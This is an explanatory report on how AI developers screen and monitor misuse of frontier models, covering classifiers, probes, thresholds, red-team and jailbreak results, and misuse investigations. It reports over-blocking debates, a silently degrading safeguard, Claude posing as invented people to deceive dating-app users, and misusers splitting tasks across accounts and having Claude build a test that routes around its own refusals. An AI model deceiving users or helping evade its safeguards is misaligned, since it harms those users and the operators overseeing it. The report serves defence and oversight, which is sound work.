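Applicants submit a passport or a company's registration details and describe their work, and the operator then monitors their use. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default, including business customers' traffic, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic promises not to train models on this data, to log every time staff view it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It is also preparing a system that would run automated monitoring on records in the customer's own storage. That should suit a bank or hospital with confidential files, but it doesn't help researchers who don't want to submit a passport.

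A freelance tester can't apply for the stronger tier at either company, however skilled he is. Foreign researchers may be even worse off, because Daybreak isn't available in every region and better evidence can't make up for being in an excluded country. Applicants also have little recourse when the operator makes a mistake. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. When OpenAI found a fault in its own process, it removed access from the affected Blue users, apologised, and asked them to reapply with no guarantee of success.

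The companies respond that everyday defensive work needs no vetting, and they have funded defenders who have little money of their own. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to a programme that gives priority to water and electricity systems, local governments and community banks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*. About 2,000 organisations have Daybreak approval, and after attacks on American water systems OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits. This helps a poor water utility, but not a skilled freelancer or a researcher in the wrong country, whose problem is eligibility.

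The concern about concentration is harder to answer. Some of the world's largest technology companies had Mythos Preview for two months before the public could use a model of that class, even one with safeguards. Starting with them made sense because a flaw in their software can expose many people, and a head start only works if few have it. But that reason weakens as the head start gets longer. Products such as the Mythos scanner spread the benefits more widely, but small firms remain customers of whoever holds the model. Anthropic also decides who qualifies, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

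### Records that let an operator stop one group

The evidence an operator collects before granting access also helps it investigate misuse that its checks missed. In the campaigns against Claude, accounts that looked unrelated shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic used such records to connect the accounts, and it traced some of DeepSeek's to particular researchers. An operator that can make these connections can ban a whole network instead of one account at a time. It can also recognise the hospital attacker if he returns with a new email address and the same card.

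Tiers also help because the operator can switch each one off separately. If the operator found a stolen credential in a tier for offensive testing, it could suspend that tier, or just one customer's project within it, without interrupting incident responders.

A developer can only separate users by facts it has recorded. In June 2026, a US government order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Recording every user's nationality in advance would have allowed a narrower response, but it would have considerably reduced users' privacy, and the next order might depend on a different fact.

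When users reach a model through a deployer, such as the travel company, the deployer could prevent much of this difficulty simply by attaching a random but permanent code to each customer's requests. The developer would not learn anyone's name, but it could see that a single customer had sent forty suspicious prompts and block that code without affecting other customers.

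## Blocking harmful requests as they arrive

A man with an ordinary account asks a chatbot to write a program that breaks into a hospital's payroll server. Access controls block him from the specialised tools, but he can still send any request to the general model. The operator has a few seconds to decide whether he gets an answer, and only software can make that decision for so many requests.

### One request through the checks

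The first safeguard is the model itself, which developers train on examples of requests to decline. This training works well when people ask plainly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a test across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without outside safeguards, Mythos 5 responded harmlessly to 97.09 percent of the harmful requests and refused 0.03 percent of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects.

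An operator can strengthen this training with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed ahead of every conversation. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, Fable scored 94.67 percent on harmful requests without a system prompt and 99.53 percent with the one Anthropic uses on its website. A deployer such as the travel company doesn't get those instructions automatically and has to write its own.

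Trained refusal does much worse against people who work to get around it. In 2025, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 86 percent succeeded. Adding the company's first generation of classifiers cut that to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

An input classifier examines the request before the model answers. To train one, Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for example, but not making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Another model then generates training examples from the rules. For its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic started with a set of rule-breaking exchanges, added attacks written by automated red-teamers, and gave extra weight to long tasks by agents, because those make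 large-scale abuse possible.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished. This catches some harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. But some harm is clear only when the question and answer are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a single classifier that follows the whole exchange. It needed about 50 percent more computing than the older pair of separate input and output classifiers.

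To bring the cost down, they added a check on the model's internal activity. A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, on the way to each token (a word or part of a word). A linear probe turns those numbers into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *c*)

Here *a* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights learned in training. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results to a constant *c*, and the function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for one open-weight model, the probe takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't set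 off an alarm.

In their final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the verdict combines both scores. They ran it for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which normally means recording a system's verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. The system used 3.5 percent as much computing as the older pair of classifiers. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards have the same two-stage design.

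Once the score is high enough, the operator can block the answer, warn the user, or send the request to a weaker model as a fallback. A warning tells the user that he may be breaking the rules but lets him continue, which suits minor matters. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic used a fallback, sending flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and telling the user so. The man asking about the payroll server would get no more help than Opus 4.8 would have given him anyway, and Opus 4.8 might well refuse too.

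Anthropic concludes from its tests that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with cybersecurity than Opus 4.8 does, but this holds only as long as the classifiers fire. In 410 attempts at writing browser exploits, they fired 407 times, but after 27 turns on average, so a long task can be well under way before the system stops it.

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with one hidden safeguard, which made the model's answers less effective if someone seemed to be using it to develop a competing frontier model. Willison (2026) criticised this as apparently the first silent intervention that Anthropic had announced. Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed its description of the safeguard to a fallback to an Opus model. Hiding a safeguard keeps attackers from learning that they have been detected, but it also leaves wrongly flagged users relying on degraded answers without knowing it.

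### Choosing a threshold when harm is rare

A classifier scores each request, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system blocks it. A lower threshold stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The choice is difficult mainly because harmful requests are rare.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are true is called precision:

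precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are harmful. Here *b* is one in 100,000, and precision is 0.19 percent, or about one true alarm in 527. Perfect detection would barely change this, since it would add only five true alarms. For half the alarms to be true, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000.

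The table compares this setting with some alternatives. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Setting | Detection | False positives | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 70% | 0.05% | 70 | 5,000 | 1.4% |
| Middle threshold | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 50,000 | 0.19% |
| Low threshold | 99% | 5% | 99 | 500,000 | 0.02% |
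| Two checks in sequence | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

Blocking can be worthwhile even when its precision is low. In the payroll example, each attempt that got past the safeguards raised the chance of a $200,000 theft by 2 percentage points, an average loss of $4,000 to the victims. If each harmful request is one such attempt and each wrongly blocked user loses a dollar's worth of time, moving from the high threshold to the middle one saves $100,000 by stopping 25 more harmful requests and costs honest users $45,000. Moving on to the low threshold saves only another $16,000 and costs them $450,000.

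A fallback model can change that result. If wrongly flagged users get a good substitute and lose only three cents each, the last step costs $13,500 and becomes worth taking. An operator with a good fallback can therefore block more widely. It should also do so when the possible harm is much greater than a stolen payroll. This reasoning does not extend to suspending accounts, because at these levels of precision nearly every suspended user would be innocent.

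Two checks in sequence work better than one because the first only has to narrow the search. In the table's last row, a check that uses little compute, set at the low threshold, escalates 99 harmful requests and 500,000 harmless ones. About one in 5,000 escalated requests is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 of all requests. A slower and more accurate classifier then examines only the escalated requests, flagging 96 percent of the harmful ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Together, the two checks stop as much misuse as a single check at the middle threshold, with a tenth of the false alarms.

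This works only if the two checks tend to make different mistakes. If the second check also flags the harmless requests that the first one flags, it adds little. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers did. Together, the probe and classifier also resisted a stored set of jailbreaks better than either did alone.

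Trained refusal also adds protection, because the model can decline a request that the classifiers have let through. If the model declines 90 percent of harmful requests and the classifiers catch 95 percent of the others, only 0.5 percent get an answer. This calculation no longer holds if a jailbreak works on both the model and the classifiers. Using both also means that either one can wrongly block a harmless request.

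Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05 percent across all traffic, including any real misuse. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, this is a rough upper limit on the false positive rate. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would still flag about 5,000 of them.

### What Fable 5 blocks

A threshold also presupposes that somebody has decided what counts as harmful. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

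| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
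| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to an attack | Allow |

If an employee of the hospital asks Fable 5 to repair a known flaw in the payroll server, the request is benign. Asking which of the hospital's machines are visible from the internet is low-risk dual use, and asking for a program that exploits the flaw is high-risk. The prohibited category includes some things that defenders regularly do, such as testing whether an attack can get past antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks them because they are so common in real attacks.

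The cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. If a payroll thief asks only for a persuasive letter to the payroll office, other safeguards have to stop him.

Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin includes most of the low-risk requests that Fable 5 blocks, along with some benign ones.

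The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because without it even a small failure would let a harmful request through. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets a user into the margin but no further, since the answers available there are very unlikely to do harm. More serious jailbreaks get past the margin to the harmful behaviour itself.

In September 2026, Anthropic began letting all users look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, with Fable 5.1. The model still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often have only that form while defenders usually have the source. Anthropic expected far fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was also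 better at attacks.

The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) gives two reasons. Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and legitimate research can look much like weapons development. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

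For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions triggered about 85 percent fewer fallbacks. Users could get Fable's help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and healthcare workers could get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development.

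Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. If it does, Anthropic never needed to block most of what the launch version caught.

### The argument over blocking too much

Those blocks also hindered legitimate users. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. The rate varies widely between users, and a security engineer may see a fallback to a weaker model every day while a novelist may never see one. An engineer trying to remove an intruder from a hospital network may be switched to the weaker model mid-task, while the intruder is unaffected because he may be using another company's model or no model at all.

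Ordinary programmers are affected too, since debugging a login page can look like attacking one. The improved classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5's return in July flagged more harmless coding and debugging than its predecessor. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad, but still judged Fable 5 the best model available.

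Anthropic argues that the realistic alternative was no general release. It estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In cybersecurity, it had no good way at the time to tell a hospital's security tester from a thief. Wide blocking with a fallback let most people use the model for most purposes. Anthropic could also narrow the blocks later, as it did in August and September, but it could not take back help with a weapon once given.

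CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, likewise treats over-blocking as a frequent price of resisting the strongest attacks.

The case for caution seems strong in biology, where one mistake could kill many people and the operator may be unable to correct it. The case is weaker for routine security work. Anthropic itself argues that if many available models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable find and repair it too. Blocking such work inconveniences defenders and hardly hinders attackers, except by keeping them further from more dangerous requests.

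The case also depends on access controls staying weak. Security firms whose work Fable blocks now have alternatives. In September 2026, Anthropic referred them to Opus 5, which has looser safeguards for customers in its Cyber Verification Program, and in October it began accepting applications for Mythos too. These options don't help people who can't pass the vetting, and they have the strongest grounds for complaint about a wide margin. To judge how serious that complaint is, an operator would need more than figures on fallbacks. It would also need to know how often the weaker model did the job just as well, and how much work people abandoned when it didn't.

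### How well the checks resist attack

Detection rates on ordinary harmful requests are a poor guide to how well a system resists people who keep trying, so developers pay red teams to attack it. Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader counted an answer as harmful if it contained at least half the relevant detail that an unprotected model would give. The participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, and nobody succeeded. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, got more than five answers and therefore counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

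That is about 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, against 0.019 for the older classifiers. But with only one success, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes the older system's rate. The result is encouraging, but the improvement on this measure could be due to chance.

The test's result also depended on who took part. Participants in the same programme had found no universal jailbreak for an earlier two-stage version either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The number of hours spent attacking a system is therefore a poor measure of its safety unless the attackers' skill and tools are also known.

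UK AISI's specialists have repeatedly found jailbreaks faster than such bounty programmes would suggest. According to CNAS, in February 2026 UK AISI developed a more powerful way of finding jailbreaks, and in April its specialists found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. That time can't be compared directly with the bounty hunters' 1,736 hours, because it was a specialist team's work on a different system.

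UK AISI also tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic published the institute's interim findings. Within a few hours, the testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack with tools, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. UK AISI was still improving the attack when Fable 5 launched. It warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testers had a short window and had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

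Anthropic's other tests of the launch safeguards had better results, but most were easier to pass. In a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, people made about 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. But they were attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, and they could not automate their attacks or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

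Anthropic built an automated attacker with fewer restrictions, which could take up to 400 turns and start again whenever the system blocked it. It completed 5 percent of a set of short attack tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 and 73 percent on Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. The attacker and tasks were the same each time, so these results are better evidence of improvement than the bounties, at least against that kind of attacker.

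Anthropic hired the testing firm Trajectory Labs to test Fable 5.1. Over about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, its testers tried to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. They found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they produced a working exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided. Still, the sessions show that classifiers that judge one conversation at a time are limited, because they can't detect what the user does with the answers elsewhere.

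Another firm, Gray Swan, ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and on none of the harmful ones.

Over a longer period, safeguards have become harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of request, jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes a rise from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, probably the same comparison. His team had still broken every system it tested.

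Davies also found that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, as differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. He attributes the gains to engineering effort, so an operator can't expect a new model to be safer simply because it is more capable.

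Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it doesn't expect them to be unbreakable. It hopes any remaining jailbreak will be slow and costly enough for its staff to notice before anyone can use it at scale.

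## Finding misuse that got through

Some harmful projects involve no request that a classifier has reason to block. The man who wants the hospital's payroll could use one account to request a web page that copies a login screen, another to request a script that forwards whatever people type into a form, and a third to request a polite email to staff about their pensions. Web designers and office managers ask for such things every day. Someone has to see all three requests together and know they came from one man to recognise a plan to steal passwords.

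Several cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) follow this pattern. An Iranian attacker building spyware and fake login pages to target people in Iran broke the job into ordinary web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker sent the work in fragments over later, smaller sessions. A group in northern Yemen spread its work on missile guidance software over many sessions so that none revealed the whole purpose.

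Some misuse is hard to detect from conversations alone. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. These characters chatted with at least 25,000 real people during two weeks of April 2026. The studio advertised the service as fully human and charged for messages. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor the charges were visible in the conversations.

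Operators therefore also examine stored conversations after the answers have gone out, a practice called offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the company's approach as looking at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. Offline monitoring happens too late to stop an answer, but it can run for hours or weeks instead of seconds, and it can compare many conversations and accounts.

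### From stored records to a suspect

Nobody can read millions of conversations a day, so the operator needs software to condense them. A language model can summarise each conversation in a line or two, then combine the summaries for each account so an analyst can see several weeks of the account's activity. Other software can convert the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar texts, and group those whose numbers are close. This grouping, called clustering, might show that forty accounts under different names are all making fake login pages for hospitals. But summaries lose detail, and the model may repeat a user's innocent-sounding description of what they are doing.

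Accounts used for misuse are easier to group when the misuse is automated. Someone in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, but always used the same program, which requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 picture descriptions at a time. Anthropic banned the accounts, then built detectors for these patterns because it expected the person to return with new accounts.

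Other leads come from outside the company. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, told Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI passed on a tip about people in Kenya who had returned to OpenAI's platform after being removed, and Anthropic then found an account using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50. Outsiders can often see harm that the operator can't. For example, a hospital knows that someone has stolen its payroll, even if it doesn't know which tools the thief used.

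None of these signals proves misuse, and most flagged users may well be innocent, so human investigators read the records to work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* places this work after detection and before the ban.

### One case from first signal to ban

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain and fever, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such work can help vaccine developers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

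The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, so an operator interested only in answers that got through would have stopped investigating. Anthropic continued because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute.

Investigators found that the request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention, meaning that the provider doesn't store prompts and answers. But its builders did their own work with Claude through resellers and fake accounts outside that arrangement, which probably explains how Anthropic learned so much about them. The builders knew that the classifiers' blocks bothered their academic customers, and they had added a feature that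 sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

Before the end of the month, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities.

The people behind the platform regained access within days, and within weeks they were working from consumer subscriptions under new identities. They wrote a test that failed if a forbidden biology prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code because they had described the job as reducing excessive refusals. Their customers kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The chikungunya research also advanced, and Claude helped edit its results.

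The bans therefore delayed the group very little. The investigation may have been more useful than the bans, because other companies learned from it that the platform was sending them the requests Claude refused. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could expose them to harm.

### Linking accounts and warning others

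Investigators link accounts through technical traces, such as a shared proxy server, and through what users write. Staff of Iranian propaganda bodies used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to hide their location from Anthropic, but named their employers and job titles in conversation. Anthropic grades its conclusions by confidence, and in one surveillance case it had only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

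A link between accounts doesn't show that they are used for the same purpose. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a freelance Russian team that was writing software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. In its weapons-development cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the people involved, apparently including those eight. That makes sense if the same people would otherwise have moved the drone work to another account, but it would be unfair to a colleague who only shared their internet connection.

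The account holder may also be a victim. A French-speaking activist who broke into the websites of European political parties ran the campaign on stolen API keys and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. Closing such an account would punish the company whose key was stolen, so it is better for the operator to cancel the key and warn the owner.

Warning other companies can stop misuse that a ban can't. In the dating case, Anthropic gave Apple and Google details of how the studio hid features from their app reviewers, and told other AI companies which of their models the studio was using. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that such activity is seldom confined to one platform and that some groups use several AI models. Each company then sees only part of the activity. But a company that acts on a mistaken warning without checking it repeats the mistake,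 so the warning needs to include the evidence and how confident the sender is.

### Anthropic's cases across seven areas

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people involved used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. It was a case of distillation, which here means secretly collecting a model's answers to train another model.

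| Harm area | One of the cases | After the bans |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole data on about 200 client organisations from one software provider | Anthropic worked with victims and authorities |
| Influence operations | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages | The sites had found almost no real audience |
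| Surveillance | A consultant built a phone-interception system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards | The system still runs, on local models |
| Scams and fraud | The dating apps described above | Anthropic informed app stores and AI companies |
| Biological misuse | The chikungunya platform | The group returned within days |
| Conventional weapons | The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success | The group already had simulation tools that work without Claude |
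| Distillation | The Chinese company Alibaba collected over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 | When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba moved to another |

A ban works best while the misuser still needs the model. The fake news sites needed a constant supply of articles, but the Malian system no longer needed Claude once it was built.

Better safeguards also push some misuse to other models. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up after Fable's safeguards interfered. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable was absent from nearly all the other cases, which is encouraging, but it was public for less than three months of the period and was suspended for part of that time.

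### What 832 banned accounts reveal

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the 832 are not a random sample of banned accounts, let alone of attackers.

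Of these accounts, 560, or 67 percent, had used Claude to develop malware. That figure measures how common malware development was among well-documented banned accounts, not the share of all malware that people write with AI or the share of Claude users who write malware. It also includes accounts whose malware may never have been used. Malicious code may be easier to recognise in a log than other steps of an attack, which would raise the figure.

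Far fewer accounts, 54 (6.5 percent), used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network they had already entered. Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more people asking for help inside live networks.

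The most dangerous group could be recognized only by how it combined steps. The group, whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum score of 100. It used 30 of the catalogued techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, so a monitor that merely counted suspicious techniques could easily have missed it. It stood out because its software let Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carry out one stage of the attack after another on its own.

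In its original account of that campaign, Anthropic said it spent the ten days after detection mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. A thorough investigation reduces the chance that an attacker keeps a spare account, but an intrusion can succeed in far less than ten days. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that long may protect later victims, but it comes too late for the current one. The ten days also don't include the time the campaign ran before Anthropic noticed it.

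### OpenAI's reports and the severity scale

OpenAI's reports in 2026 concentrate on influence operations, which are attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. In June it described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that had joined in American arguments about AI. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a sham research institute with copied academic work and an index of national sovereignty favorable to Russia. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026), the audiences were fairly small, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel.

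The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, reached further. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1 to Category 6, with Category 1 for content confined to one community on one platform. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that a Russian operation in Latin America, which used a front research centre, was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. An Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles in small and medium online outlets under seven invented names. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the accompanying social media comments Category 2. Anthropic uses the same scale, and the highest rating in its September report is Category 4, for Russian-directed broadcasts on a radio station in the Central African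 Republic.

These categories measure how far the content spread, which may have had little to do with the AI model, so a high category is weak evidence of uplift. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unknown superior. The research centre's local employees produced much of its published material themselves and apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

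The progress reports gave OpenAI an unusual view of the operation, but they exaggerated its success. In one, the Russians claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. It also found that the Russians had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so it could not rely on their claims.

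### Misuse that nobody has counted

Anthropic and OpenAI can describe only the misuse they found, and Anthropic chose its September cases for being notable or new rather than typical. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection, or greater willingness to publish. Nobody can tell from such reports how much misuse the companies missed.

An operator could plant tests to measure what share of misuse its monitoring team catches. Contractors would run realistic but harmless imitations of misuse on the live service, without telling the team, and count how many it found. The result would apply only to methods of misuse the contractors thought of.

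Random audits avoid that limitation but need very large samples. If reviewers examined 3,000 randomly chosen accounts and found no misuse, they could be 95 percent confident that misusers held fewer than about one account in 1,000. On a service with 10 million accounts, nearly 10,000 could still belong to misusers. Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by sampling more accounts from groups where misuse is more likely, then correcting their estimates for the oversampling. In a related approach, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

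Another method compares two independent ways of finding misuse. Suppose internal monitoring finds *n*<sub>1</sub> operations in a year, outside tips reveal *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* appear on both lists. The estimated total is

*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

In an invented example, internal monitoring finds 80 misuse operations and outside tips identify 20, with 8 on both lists. Monitoring caught 8 of the 20 that outsiders knew about, so it probably caught about 40 percent of all operations, which puts the estimated total at 200. The two lists together contain 92, which leaves an estimated 108 that nobody found. Clumsy operations are probably more likely to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low.

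Prevented harm is even harder to measure, because it depends on what would have happened without the ban. Anthropic can't follow an influence operation once the content leaves Claude, so it has to rely on public reporting and other companies' data. AI companies could at least publish four dates for each case: the first harmful request, the first flag, the last ban, and any known return. If several companies pooled these records, they could also see how often a banned group continued with another company's model. If a group resumes elsewhere within a week, the ban has delayed its project by up to a week, so the whole project should not count as prevented harm.

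### Privacy and the 30-day rule

All of this requires records of what people wrote. The 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos, which took effect on 9 June 2026, lets Anthropic keep records longer than 30 days if they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but businesses that had zero data retention lost it for Fable, even when they used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

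Business customers pushed back, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, which names Microsoft among the companies that reacted. A bank or hospital may have promised its own clients that no outside company will store their data. In September, Anthropic responded by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the plan to monitor records in customers' own storage. Customers will also set their own retention policies, according to The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models*. A month before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had announced a way to monitor its frontier models without retaining customers' prompts and outputs. Anthropic has also told some organisations that they may use Fable with zero retention.

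The new arrangement meets much of the objection, but it could make investigation harder. Investigators expose a project spread over several accounts by comparing records, which is more difficult when the records are scattered. A customer who misuses the system would also hold the evidence of that misuse. The chikungunya platform shows that people do look for services that keep no records. Even the original rule had gaps, because if an attacker spreads a project over three months, the records contain only about a third of it at any one time, unless an early part raises suspicion.

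Longer retention would close that gap, but more of other users' conversations could then be stolen or obtained by court order. Investigators may also see data from people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic discovered that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. In one case, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise had entered internal code and working passwords, believing he was using Moonshot's model.

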